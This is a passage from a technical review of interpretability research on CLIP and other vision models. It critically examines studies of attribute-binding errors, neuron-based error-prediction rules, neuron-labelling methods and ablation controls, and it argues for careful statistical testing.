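Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues compared $S$ with two properties of the image embeddings: the distance between the average embeddings for the two features, and the proportion of images that lay closer to the average for the wrong feature. Pairs with a higher $S$ tended to have closer averages and more misplaced images, but the researchers call the correlation weak.

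Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because $S$ does not measure overlap. Each neuron's affinities sum to one, so the denominator drops out and $S$ is the sum of the two features' affinities. A neuron with affinities of 0.4 and 0 counts as much as one with 0.2 and 0.2, though only the second responds to both features. Adding up the smaller of the two affinities would measure overlap better.

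The misplaced images are not binding errors either. The test uses no captions, and when an image of a circle lies closer to the average for squares than to the average for circles, the error is about shape and doesn't assign a colour to the wrong object.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues observed neurons that respond to several features, but they did not show that these neurons cause binding errors. They did not ablate any neurons or compare neurons' activations on pictures that CLIP binds wrongly with those on pictures it binds correctly. In their conclusion, they call the overlap a key bottleneck, but they leave a more direct causal link to future work.

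Their two other analyses do not fill this gap. In the first, they reduced the embeddings of CIFAR-10 photographs to two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points together. Most classes formed separate clusters, with some overlap among dogs, cats, horses and deer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues read this as a hint that concepts are entangled, but one would expect similar animals to have similar embeddings. Each photograph is also labelled with only one object, so the plot can't show whether CLIP mixes up the attributes of two objects.

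The second analysis used Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by the gradient of a caption's score and turns the result into a heatmap. The heatmap for "a green circle" highlighted the green circle. The picture had no green square, and the heatmap for "a green square" highlighted both a red square and the green circle. In a photograph of a dog behind a flower pot, the heatmap for "a dog" was concentrated on the dog, while the one for "a dog behind a pot" was scattered.

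The green square illustrates the problem well, but an encoder that binds correctly might produce the same heatmap, since both objects match half of the phrase. Comparing this picture's scores for "a green square" and "a red square" would be more informative. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also describe taking the gradients at the last MLP block, but that block's outputs on the patches cannot affect the embedding, which comes from the class token alone. The gradient at the patches is therefore zero, so the heatmaps must depend on the class token's gradient or on an earlier layer.

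### The geometric account

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) analyze the shared embedding space without considering the network. They assume ideal encoders that can place every image and text wherever it fits best. If binding fails even then, better neurons or more training cannot fix it.

In their notation, $\mathbf i(x)$ is the embedding of an image of object $x$, $\mathbf t(x)$ is the embedding of its name, and $\mathbf i(x_a)$ is the embedding of an image in which $x$ has attribute $a$. All embeddings have length one. An ideal space has to meet several conditions, of which two matter most here. The first is that an image matches the names of the objects in it better than other names:

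$$\mathbf i(x,y)\cdot\big(\mathbf t(x)-\mathbf t(z)\big)>0$$

for any object $z$ that is not in the picture.

The other is that swapping the attributes of two objects changes the embedding:

$$\mathbf i(x_a,y_b)\cdot\mathbf i(x_b,y_a)<1$$

Kang and colleagues argue that no space can meet both. Their first lemma concerns images with two objects. They look for the vector that is as similar as possible to the embeddings of the two objects and as dissimilar as possible to those of all the others. If the embeddings of all objects roughly cancel out when added together, the best choice is the normalised sum:

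$$\mathbf i(x,y)=\frac{\mathbf i(x)+\mathbf i(y)}{\lVert \mathbf i(x)+\mathbf i(y)\rVert}$$

The second lemma adds attributes. A red car should still be close to other cars, so its embedding is mostly that of a car, plus a small amount of the text embedding for "red":

$$\mathbf i(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,\mathbf i(x)+p\,\mathbf t(a)$$

Here $\delta$ is small, and $p$ depends only on $\delta$ and on how similar the object's embedding is to that of the attribute. For a car and a ball, which Kang and colleagues assume to be equally similar to "red", $p$ is therefore the same. A red car and a black ball then add up to

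$$(1-\delta)\big(\mathbf i(\text{car})+\mathbf i(\text{ball})\big)+p\,\mathbf t(\text{red})+q\,\mathbf t(\text{black})$$

before normalisation, where $q$ plays the role of $p$ for "black". A black car and a red ball give exactly the same sum. In the terms used above, $z_1=z_2$, so CLIP must choose the same caption for both pictures and get one of them wrong. No neuron is at fault, because the pairing disappears in the addition.

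### A gap in the proof

The first condition only requires some similarities to be larger than others. Kang and colleagues replace it with a stricter one, which requires the embedding to be the best possible solution to their optimisation problem. But with a finite number of objects, the inequalities still hold if every embedding moves by a small enough amount. One could therefore shift the embedding of the red car with the black ball slightly in one direction and that of the black car with the red ball slightly in the other. Shifting the caption embeddings the same way would let CLIP tell the pictures apart. The lemmas show that one particular arrangement cannot represent binding, which is weaker than the impossibility Kang and colleagues claim.

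In a test that added random noise to the embeddings, the two pictures' cosine similarity stayed close to 1. But a classifier needs only a small difference between them if it points in a useful direction. Training could produce such a difference, whereas random noise would do so only by chance.

Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, tested whether training can teach CLIP to match attributes to the right objects. They trained small CLIP models from scratch on pictures of digits that varied in colour, thickness, rotation and three other attributes. With data that imitated real captions, which often leave out objects and attributes, the largest model chose the correct caption over one with the attribute swapped between objects in 50 to 74% of cases, depending on the attribute. When the training pictures always contained two objects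 and the captions described both in suitable detail, it chose correctly in 98 to 100% of cases. These percentages cover only images on which the model recognised the attribute for both objects.

This is strong evidence against a purely geometric limit. Kang and colleagues meant their proof to apply even in a simplified world, so a small artificial dataset is a fair test of it. The result does not show that the same remedy would work at CLIP's scale.

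### What the embeddings contain

Researchers can test the second lemma's prediction for the real CLIP without ablating anything. If swapped pictures had identical embeddings, no classifier could tell them apart. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP's frozen image embeddings to name the colour of a given object in a picture of two. On CLEVR, a set of scenes with simple solids in eight colours, the classifiers were right 96% of the time for combinations of colour and object unseen in training. As a control, the researchers trained an encoder only to recognise which attributes were present, and classifiers on its embeddings reached 66%. Chance accuracy is 12%, but only the gain over the control, from 66% to 96%, is evidence for binding.

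They then multiplied the text embeddings by a single trained matrix and left both encoders unchanged. Accuracy at choosing between swapped captions on CLEVR rose from 58% to 95%. Kang and colleagues had argued that re-projecting the embeddings could not help, which would be true if the embeddings were identical. The image embedding evidently contains the pairing of attributes with objects, but in directions that the difference between the two captions' original embeddings does not include. The matrix slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures of single objects.

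This also counts against overlapping neurons as the main cause, at least in simple scenes, because these neurons have not destroyed the information. The matrix changes each neuron's share of the score gap without changing any activation, much as renaming the class "tusker" did.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* suggests keeping the first lemma of the geometric account, since it finds that CLIP's embedding of a whole scene breaks down into a sum of object embeddings. The second lemma fails if the embedding of a red car contains a term specific to that combination, in addition to a car term and a red term. Such terms differ between the swapped pictures, and the difference remains when the object embeddings are added.

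In Koishigarina and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell from about 90% in scenes with two objects to about 60% in scenes with many. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of uncertainty about which objects are present that a representation resolves beyond what the list of features reveals. For CLIP's ViT-L/14, the share was 47.7% on pictures with seven colours and seven shapes. In DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, a related measure was 48.5% for the class token and 92.2% for the patches. If CLIP is similar, much of the loss occurs when attention moves information from the patches to the class token, so units involved in that step would be worth examining. Huang and colleagues caution that a probe can find information that the model never uses.

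### Telling the accounts apart

Measuring $(z_1-z_2)\cdot(t_1-t_2)$ on many mirrored pairs would distinguish between the explanations. If the product is zero because $z_1$ and $z_2$ coincide, the geometric account is right. The linear classifier results already make this unlikely for pictures of two objects. If the embeddings differ but the product is still close to zero, the two encoders represent the pairing in different directions. The trained matrix suggests that this is the usual case.

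The product could also be positive while CLIP gets one of the two pictures wrong. Suppose $z_1\cdot(t_1-t_2)$ is 0.012 and $z_2\cdot(t_1-t_2)$ is 0.008. CLIP then chooses the first caption for both pictures, although the embeddings differ in the right direction. If a group of neurons adds 0.010 to both values, removing the group leaves 0.002 and −0.002, and both answers are correct. The claim about overlapping neurons would be supported only if ablating neurons that respond to several features corrected such pairs more often than ablating equally strong neurons that respond to one. The ablation would also have to leave CLIP no worse at recognising the colours and shapes themselves.

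## Activation rules that predict misclassification

A program can also search for activations that accompany errors, without a theory of what causes them. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) applies a tool of the same name to photographs of cars and trucks. The tool produces rules such as "if neuron 396 is below one threshold, neuron 188122 is below another, and three further conditions hold, CLIP will misclassify this car".

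### The images and the neurons

CLIP's ViT-L/14 correctly classified 98.12% of 5,173 car and truck images from the RIVAL-10 dataset and misclassified the other 97. Gopinath and colleagues used those 97 images and 400 correctly classified ones. Their percentages imply that they used 348 of these images for training and 149 for testing.

For each image they recorded the inputs to the MLP block of layer 18 (of 24), which are residual stream values after layer normalisation. They call these inputs "neurons", whereas most studies use the term for the values after the MLP's non-linearity. They also counted each of the 1,024 channels separately at each of the 257 positions (256 patches and the class token), which gives 263,168 "neurons" per image.

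If the neurons are numbered in the usual order, with the class token first, neuron 396 belongs to the class token and neuron 188122 to a single patch in the lower half of the image. The condition on neuron 188122 depends on what that patch shows, so the rule could fail if the same car were slightly further left.

### How the rules arise

Prophecy gives the activations and the outcomes to a standard program for learning decision trees. The program finds the neuron and threshold that best separate the outcomes, splits the images into two groups at that threshold, and then repeats the process within each group. A group that it doesn't split further is called a leaf. The conditions on the path to a leaf form a rule.

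Prophecy keeps a rule only if all training images in its leaf have the same outcome. Every rule therefore has 100% training precision, so this figure is not evidence that the rule works.

In one of two experiments, Gopinath and colleagues distinguished four outcomes: misclassified cars, correctly classified cars, correctly classified trucks and misclassified trucks. They list one rule for each. These are the two for cars:

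| Neuron | Misclassified car | Correctly classified car |
|---|---|---|
| 396 | ≤ −2.909 | ≤ −2.909 |
| 188122 | ≤ 6.002 | ≤ 6.002 |
| 157846 | ≤ 4.471 | ≤ 4.471 |
| 203801 | > 2.509 | ≤ 2.509 |
| 239132 | > 1.152 | no condition |
| 88270 | no condition | ≤ 4.828 |

The first three conditions are identical because both rules are paths through the same tree and split only at neuron 203801. Neuron 396 comes first in all four rules, and both truck rules require its activation to be above −2.909, so it seems to separate cars from trucks. It can't distinguish misclassified cars from correctly classified ones, even though it appears in the rule for errors.

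### Results on new images

Four measures describe how well a rule works. Coverage is the percentage of all images that satisfy the rule. Precision is the percentage of those images that have the predicted outcome, and recall is the percentage of images with that outcome that satisfy the rule. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Each cell gives the training figure, then the test figure. The image counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

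| Outcome | Images | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, misclassified | 20 / 21 | 1.4 / 3.4 | 100 / 20.0 | 25.0 / 4.8 | 40.0 / 7.7 |
| Car, correct | 150 / 50 | 32.8 / 29.5 | 100 / 59.1 | 76.0 / 52.0 | 86.4 / 55.3 |
| Truck, correct | 150 / 50 | 33.6 / 30.9 | 100 / 58.7 | 78.0 / 54.0 | 87.6 / 56.3 |
| Truck, misclassified | 28 / 28 | 2.9 / 4.7 | 100 / 42.9 | 35.7 / 10.7 | 52.6 / 17.1 |

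The rule for misclassified cars rests on five training images. Five test images satisfied it, but only one was a misclassified car. Since 21 of the 149 test images were misclassified cars, a random selection of five would include at least one of them more than half the time. The rule for misclassified trucks was right for three of seven test images, where a random selection of seven would average 1.3. A random selection would do at least as well about one time in eight, so the truck result is weak evidence at best.

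The rules for correct classifications score better, with a precision of 59% compared with 34% for random picks, but a rule can beat random picks just by recognizing that the image shows a car (or a truck). CLIP classified 50 of the 71 cars in the test set correctly, so a program that picked out every car, without any information about CLIP's answers, would predict "car, correct" with 70% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 83. The rule's F1 of 55.3 therefore doesn't show that it detects anything about correctness.

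The other experiment avoids this problem because it distinguished only correct from incorrect classifications. The rule for errors covered 21 of the 48 errors in the training set. In the test set, 11 images satisfied it and four of them were errors, compared with 3.6 expected by chance. The rule for correct classifications applied to 103 test images, of which CLIP had classified 69 (67.0%) correctly. CLIP had classified 67.1% of all test images correctly, so the rule did no better than picking 103 images at random. Its F1 was 68, lower than the 80 that would result from predicting that every image was classified correctly.

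The test results give little support for Gopinath and colleagues' claim that these rules show potential for capturing what drives the model's behaviour. The tables also average training and test F1, which makes the rules look better than they are because the training score comes from the images used to build the tree. For misclassified cars, this average is 23.85.

The results would look even worse at the natural frequency of errors. About a third of the test images were misclassified, compared with fewer than 2% of the original 5,173. The two-outcome rule for errors flagged 8.2% of the misclassified test images and 7.0% of the correctly classified ones. At those rates, it would flag about 360 of the 5,173 images, and eight of those would be misclassified.

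Prophecy did better on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where a rule for errors had a test precision of 80% and a recall of 30%. The rule used a layer with 32 neurons, and accidental patterns are far less likely among 32 neurons than among 263,168.

### How five errors can fit by chance

If the values of all 263,168 neurons were independent random numbers, unrelated to errors, could a rule still separate five particular images from the other 343 in the training set?

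A single condition would separate the five images from the rest if they had the five highest or the five lowest values on some neuron. This is very unlikely, because there are about 41 billion ways to choose five images out of 348 and only 526,336 chances of a match, two for each neuron.

Two conditions are usually enough. The probability that all five images are among the 27 highest on a given neuron is

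$$\binom{27}{5}\Big/\binom{348}{5}\approx\frac{1}{512{,}000}$$

With 526,336 chances, we can expect to find about one neuron on which a threshold keeps all five images and removes all but 22 of the others. The probability that the five have the highest values among the remaining 27 on a given neuron is 1 in 80,730, so six or seven of the 526,336 chances should succeed. We can therefore expect two conditions to isolate the five images by chance, and the rule for misclassified cars has five conditions.

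Real activations are not independent, since neighbouring patches often have similar values. But by the same calculation, three conditions would be enough even with only 10,000 independent neurons. The learning program can also group any of the 20 misclassified cars together, rather than five particular images, which makes an accidental fit easier.

A simple control would be to shuffle the outcomes among the training images and rebuild the tree. If leaves with five errors are just as common after shuffling, a leaf of that size is not evidence of a real pattern.

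### Counting active latents

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) largely avoided the problem of too many candidates by reducing each image to one number, the count of active sparse autoencoder latents. They trained one autoencoder with 49,152 latents on the residual stream at each layer of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32.

The number of active latents rose when Suresh and colleagues cut images into squares and shuffled them. The increase was largest in layer 6, where the average rose from 966 to 1,004 with the smallest squares. They interpret this as the encoder activating more concepts when the input is confusing. They then tested whether a linear classifier could predict from the layer-6 count which ImageNet images CLIP misclassifies, using ten-fold cross-validation on 9,000 images.

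The prediction had an AUROC of 64.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Dreyer and colleagues used the same measure of separation. Chance is 50%, so the prediction is clearly better than chance, but weak. If 64.8% were an accuracy, it might be worthless, because a predictor that always answers "correct" is right as often as CLIP is. Prophecy's two-outcome rule for errors would have an AUROC of about 50.6%.

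A second predictor used the pattern of active latents instead of their number. It reached 64.5, so knowing which latents were active did not improve on the count. This result is of little use for tracing errors to units, because a count doesn't identify any particular latent. CLIP made more errors on images with shuffled squares, and both predictors did slightly worse, at 61.3 and 61.5.

The count also probably does not measure the number of concepts. The residual stream in this encoder has only 768 dimensions, fewer than the number of latents the autoencoder activates. A high count may just mean that the activations are unusual and take more latents to reconstruct.

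### CLIP's own confidence

The probability that CLIP assigns to its own answer is a much better predictor. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 80.8 for it on ImageNet with a ViT-B/32, and *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 81.0 with a ViT-B/16. The comparison with 64.8 isn't exact, because the encoders had different weights, but 16 points is a large difference. It would be useful to know whether combining this probability with the number of active latents predicts errors better than the probability alone.

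Even a score of 81 is modest in practice. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct answers also accepted 73% of the wrong ones.

Lafon and colleagues also trained networks to predict errors. With the image embedding alone, the AUROC was 78.7, slightly below that of CLIP's own probability. Adding the text embedding of the predicted class raised it to 88.8, and adding a weighted mixture of all the class names raised it to 89.5. This fits the formula for the score gap, in which each unit's contribution depends on the difference between two text embeddings. Prophecy's rules and the latent counts use only activations from the image encoder, which may limit how well they predict errors.

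### Why a predictor need not be a cause

A low probability for the class CLIP chose predicts an error because it means that other classes scored almost as high. CLIP computes this probability from the same scores that determine its answer, so the low probability doesn't cause the error.

A neuron's activity can predict errors without causing them. Suppose a neuron is active on blurred photographs. Blur makes objects harder to recognise, so the neuron will be active on many misclassified images. But if it adds the same amount to every class's score, removing its contribution would not correct any of the errors.

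A neuron can also cause errors without helping to predict them. Suppose another neuron adds 0.02 to the score gap on every image. It causes all the errors in which the gap is between 0 and 0.02, since removing it would correct them. But its activation is the same on correct and incorrect classifications, so no decision tree could use it to distinguish them. A constant contribution like this could produce the kind of advantage that the class "fig" has.

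Even if the rule for misclassified cars had held for every test image, it would not show that neuron 203801 raised the wrong class's score. Showing that would require ablating the neuron and comparing the effect with that of ablating other neurons.

Prophecy can also pass a rule to Marabou, a program that tries to prove that the rule holds for every input in a certain region. For the digit network, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. Such a proof shows which class the network outputs, but it can't show that the output is correct, because most possible inputs in the region have no true label. Gopinath and colleagues report no proofs for CLIP.

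Suresh and colleagues used the latents of a language model, Gemma 2B-IT, to predict how much invented content its summaries would contain, then zeroed the ten latents that mattered most for the prediction. In the 252 worst cases, the average score for invented content fell from 0.91 to 0.72. This suggests that the latents affect the summaries, although scores selected for being high would probably fall somewhat after any change to the model. For CLIP's misclassifications, they report only the prediction, so the number of active latents may rise on difficult images without affecting the answer.

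## How neuron explanations are tested

An explanation such as "CLIP took this landbird for a waterbird because of its water neuron" combines three claims: the label is right (the neuron responds to water), the neuron affects the score for "waterbird", and the neuron accounts for the error. One can be true while another is false. A correctly labeled neuron may raise both classes' scores equally and so not explain the error, and the neuron that produced the error may respond to reflections instead of water.

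Dreyer and colleagues use deletion and insertion tests to check neurons' effect on the score, but self-repair complicates such tests for neurons in earlier layers. Labels and errors need separate tests.

### Labels and near misses

Labels based on a unit's top-activating images can be wrong when two things tend to appear together. Most photographs of a spider's web also contain a spider, so most of the top images for a unit that responds to webs will also show spiders.

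Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, add near misses to the top images. For each of the 30 images that activate a unit most, they find the image with the most similar CLIP embedding among those that activate the unit less than average. Let $\phi^+$ be the embedding of the top image and $\phi^-$ that of its near miss, both scaled to length one. They compute

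$$v=\phi^+-\gamma\,(\phi^+\cdot\phi^-)\,\phi^-$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ removes everything in the first embedding that points in the direction of the second, and setting $\gamma=0$ removes nothing. The new method adds up the 30 vectors, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and selects the label whose text embedding best fits the sum. For one SAE latent, methods without near misses produced the label "spider" or "garden spider". The near misses showed insects and spiders but no webs, and the new method produced "spider web".

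To test the labels, Bouanani and colleagues took the 200 most active units from each of four sources: two ResNets trained on ImageNet's labels and two SAEs trained on CLIP's ViT-B/32. They used an image generator to make pictures of each label and measured how strongly the pictures activated the unit, as a percentage of its highest activation on ImageNet photographs. They also computed an AUROC, which measures how well the unit's activation separated the generated pictures from 500 random photographs. The third measure, which used only real photographs, is the correlation between the unit's activation and the similarity of photograph and label according to SigLIP, a model much like CLIP. The table gives averages over the four sources, with ImageNet-21k class names as the possible labels.

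| Labelling method | Activation on generated pictures | AUROC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens (average of the top images) | 35.7% | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| CLIP-Dissect (also matches top images to texts) | 38.5% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Near misses, $\gamma=1$ | 40.9% | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Near misses, $\gamma=0.5$ | 39.5% | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Linear Explanations (uses all activations) | 37.1% | 0.87 | 0.28 |

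Near misses improve on the plain average of the top images in every column, but the best method depends on the test. Linear Explanations fits labels to a unit's whole range of activations, so it has an advantage when the test is a correlation over many photographs. Its correlation of 0.28 still means that a label accounts for only about 8% of the variation in a unit's activation. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise in SigLIP's ratings, but even the best available label can leave out most of what the unit does.

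A correct label can fail a test that uses generated pictures if the label is ambiguous. If a neuron labelled "crane" responds to the bird, the generator may produce pictures of the machine instead.

Subtracting near misses can also remove too much. One latent responded to elephants, and its near misses were other animals in similar surroundings. The subtraction removed most of the animal-related information, so the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma=0.5$, it chose "African elephant".

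### The skin-lesion study

This problem was worse in a medical test. Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 latents of an SAE trained on a CLIP model for skin lesions, using 16 top images and 16 near misses per latent. They had no suitable image generator, so they measured only the correlation, using a dermatology model instead of SigLIP. The possible labels were the eight diagnoses in the dataset. They then added labels that GPT-5.2 wrote after seeing the top images, either alone or with the near misses.

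| Labelling method | Diagnoses only | Plus labels from top images | Plus labels from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Near misses, $\gamma=1$ | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Near misses, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

When only the diagnoses were available, full subtraction did worst because close-up photographs of skin look much alike. The average similarity between top images and near misses was 0.96. For a pair with that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1-0.96^2}=0.28$, in which small accidental differences between two photographs can outweigh what the unit responds to.

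Half-strength subtraction with the largest choice of labels had the highest value, 0.25. That is about 0.02 above CLIP-Dissect, roughly the standard error of either figure, so 64 latents are too few to show which method is better. The effect of the label source was more consistent. Every method did better with labels from both sets of images than with labels from the top images alone, although CLIP-Dissect barely improved.

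Several methods labelled one latent "trichoscopic close-up", after the technique used to take the pictures. The near misses showed that this label was wrong, because they were taken with the same technique but did not activate the latent. Full subtraction gave the label "longitudinal nail streaks". A researcher who trusted the first label might have wrongly attributed a misdiagnosis to the imaging technique.

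### Generating and removing the named concept

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for neuron labels by trial and error. A language model is given a list of labels with the activation each one produced, and it proposes a new label. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt to summarise the top three labels, *LINE* picks the label with the highest score.

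For example, the list for neuron 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places began with "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the third round the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the final label. That label omits pool tables, although they activate the neuron more than dumbbells do. If this neuron caused an error on a picture of a pool table, the label would mislead the researcher.

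Zaigrajew and colleagues tested their labels on 100 neurons in each of six networks, none of them CLIP. The labels had an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, the best of three other methods. Their method searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the neuron, and the test uses pictures from the same generator, which could raise the score. When they used a different generator for the search, the AUROC was 0.93, so this overlap explains only a small part of the lead.

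The results are weaker on the correlation test with real photographs. The average correlation was 0.047, compared with 0.041 for the next best method. Taking the best label from the initial list, without any search, gave 0.045, although its AUROC was lower, at 0.90. The search therefore finds labels that produce higher activations but predict the neuron's activity on real photographs hardly any better. Bouanani and colleagues' correlations are about five times as high, perhaps partly because they chose the most active units.

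Zaigrajew and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which they removed the concept named in a neuron's label from photographs. They instructed an image-editing model to remove, for example, the volcano, and measured the neuron's activation before and after. In the examples, the activations of two neurons labelled "volcano" and "steam train" dropped to nearly zero. Another neuron's activation fell in five of six pictures and rose in one. The editing model sometimes left part of the object in place or changed something else, and a change in image resolution could lower the activation by itself.

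These are selected examples with no average drop reported, so they don't show how often the labels pass this test. Removing a different object of similar size from the same photograph would be a useful control for how much of the drop comes from editing the image. Even a perfect result would support only the label, because it would show that the neuron responds to the volcano without showing that the neuron affects CLIP's answer.

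### Neurons that respond to something missing

Top-activating images are a poor guide to a neuron that becomes more active when a concept is absent, because the concept does not appear in them. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs only a positive connection from something usually present and a negative connection from a unit that detects the concept. Its top-activating images then show only what is usually present.

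To find the missing concept, Hesse and colleagues looked at the image patches with the lowest activation before the non-linearity. They tested these patches on ImageNet classifiers. For each neuron or channel in the last layer before the classifier, they pasted a small patch into a random corner of each of the 100 images with the highest activation.

| Classifier | Average activation, no patch | With a least activating patch | With a random patch | With a most activating patch |
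|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the activation by 10% and a least activating patch lowered it by 68%. The random patch is a control, because any pasted square makes an image look unusual. The effect was smaller in the Vision Transformer, which is closest to CLIP's image encoder, and even the most activating patch did not raise the activation.

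Some channels responded to features of one dog breed, such as the Border Collie, and to the absence of features of a similar breed, such as the Leonberger. If such a channel is active on a picture of a Leonberger whose snout is hidden, it raises the score for "Border Collie" because the snout isn't visible to suppress it. A heatmap cannot show this cause because it can only highlight what is in the picture.

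Hesse and colleagues also showed that a classifier can make errors by treating the absence of a feature as evidence. They trained a classifier on skin photographs in which every benign lesion came with a colourful patch and no malignant lesion did. A standard correction discouraged the classifier from using the patch as evidence for "benign". It still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when a patch was present, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Correcting for both kinds of evidence raised this to 43%. CLIP never trained on such labels, but the way it computes its scores does not rule out the same kind of mistake.

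### Counting corrected and created errors

Once a label has passed every test, a researcher can test whether the unit accounts for errors by ablating it and counting both the errors this corrects and the new ones it creates. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 300 wrong. Ablating the unit corrects 30 errors and creates 25 new ones, while ablating a random unit as a control corrects 20 and creates 20.

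| | Errors corrected | Errors created | Net gain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | – | – | – | 70.0% |
| Chosen unit | 30 (10.0% of errors) | 25 (3.6% of correct answers) | 5 | 70.5% |
| Random unit | 20 (6.7% of errors) | 20 (2.9% of correct answers) | 0 | 70.0% |

Changing a random unit corrects some errors because the top two classes have nearly equal scores on some images. If the wrong class leads by 0.001, nearly any change to the embedding can reverse the order. The same change also turns some narrowly correct answers into errors. If near-ties are about equally common among correct and incorrect answers, a change unrelated to the errors will correct about as many as it creates.

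Saying that "ablation corrected 30 errors" exaggerates the unit's role, because about 20 of those corrections would have happened anyway. The remaining 10 or so, about 3% of all errors, might be specific to this unit. Ablating the unit also creates about five more errors than the control does, so the unit presumably helps with some classifications.

Accuracy alone shows only the net effect of intervening on a unit. A net gain of five could mean five corrections and no new errors, or 105 corrections and 100 new errors. A gain of five is also weak statistical evidence when it comes from 30 corrections and 25 new errors. If each of those 55 changed answers were equally likely to go either way, at least 30 would be corrections about 30% of the time. Researchers therefore need both counts. They should also count errors that turn into different errors, because these show that the unit affected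 the answer but not that it prevented the right one.

Ablating a random control unit should change the embedding about as much as ablating the unit being tested, at the same layer and on the same images. Kousar and Zia's shuffled ablations follow the same principle for whole blocks. If the control's contribution is only a tenth as large, ablating it might correct two errors and create two, which would make the tested unit's 30 corrections look impressive. Random units differ, so one control is too few. With 100, the researcher can count how many correct at least 30 errors when ablated.

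The test also needs fresh images that were not used to choose the unit. Suppose the number of corrections per unit follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 20. About 2% of units will then reach 30 by chance. If the researcher tried 1,000 units and reported the best, about 22 would do at least as well as the unit in the table. On new images, those 22 would average 20 corrections. A similar selection effect made Prophecy's rules look perfect on the training images before they failed on the test images.

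The test would be stronger if, before ablating anything on the fresh images, the researcher listed the errors where the unit's share of the score gap is larger than the gap itself. If the unit accounts for errors as calculated, ablating it should mostly correct errors on that list. A general disturbance would correct errors with small score gaps whether or not they were listed.

Few studies of CLIP come near this standard. Even Liu and colleagues, who used random sets of heads as controls, report only net changes in accuracy.

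### Minimal sets of concepts

Removing one unit at a time misses errors that have several causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a classifier mistakes a truck for a car, scoring "car" 0.03 higher than "truck". The concept "road" contributes 0.02 to this gap, "wheels" contributes 0.02, and everything else contributes −0.01. Erasing either concept leaves a gap of 0.01, so the answer stays wrong. Erasing both changes the gap to −0.01, so "truck" now scores higher than "car".

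Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for such combinations in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction, meaning that no concept can be dropped from the set. In this example, it is {road, wheels}. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts the researchers erase. The example has two, {road} and {wheels}, because either concept is enough to keep the answer "car".

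Canizales and colleagues represent each concept as a direction in the embedding space, not as a neuron. They compute this direction with CLIP's text encoder from captions that mention the concept. One of their three methods for erasing a concept makes the smallest change to the embedding that leaves it orthogonal to the concept's direction and keeps its dot products with the other concepts' directions the same. For ordinary classifiers, they translate the activations into CLIP's space before erasing the concept and translate them back afterwards.

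Checking every combination of 150 to 300 concepts is impossible, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction to a different one. They can then test whether a set of concepts preserves the prediction by erasing all the others at once. They report evidence for this, but the assumption can fail when some concepts support the correct class. Suppose a model mistakes a truck for a car, and "windscreen" contributes 0.03 to the gap between the "car" and "truck" scores, "cargo bed" −0.02 and everything else 0.005. Erasing both concepts leaves a gap of 0.005, so the answer is still "car". By the quick check, no concept is needed, yet erasing "windscreen" alone gives −0.015 and the correct answer, "truck".

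The search produces many sets. For trucks that a ResNet-18 misclassified, one version found about 400 contrastive sets per image, each with one or two concepts. Canizales and colleagues therefore count which sets recur across images with the same kind of error. In the four groups of images they discuss in most detail, two of which contain errors, at least one erasure method needed no more than five sets to cover every image. This is not very surprising when there are so many sets to choose from. If five sets each applied to 40% of the images, independently of one another, together they would cover 92%.

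A better test splits the images in half and compares the five most frequent sets in each half. The two lists overlapped in most cases, which would be very unlikely if the sets had arisen by chance. The sets also covered a smaller share of images when the researchers mixed several kinds of behaviour, so they are at least partly specific to one kind.

By definition, erasing the directions in a contrastive set changes the model's answer. For a misclassified image, the new answer may also be wrong. The erasure repairs the error only if it produces the correct class, and the researcher still has to check how many correct answers on other images it would make wrong.

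The names of the concepts also need testing. When zero-shot CLIP misclassified satellite images of lakes or the sea as forest, one of the most common explanations was {smoke, rat, duck}. Rats aren't visible in satellite images, so the direction for "rat" evidently overlaps with something else in these embeddings. Erasing that direction can therefore affect the answer even though its label is wrong.

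### Is a neuron the right unit?

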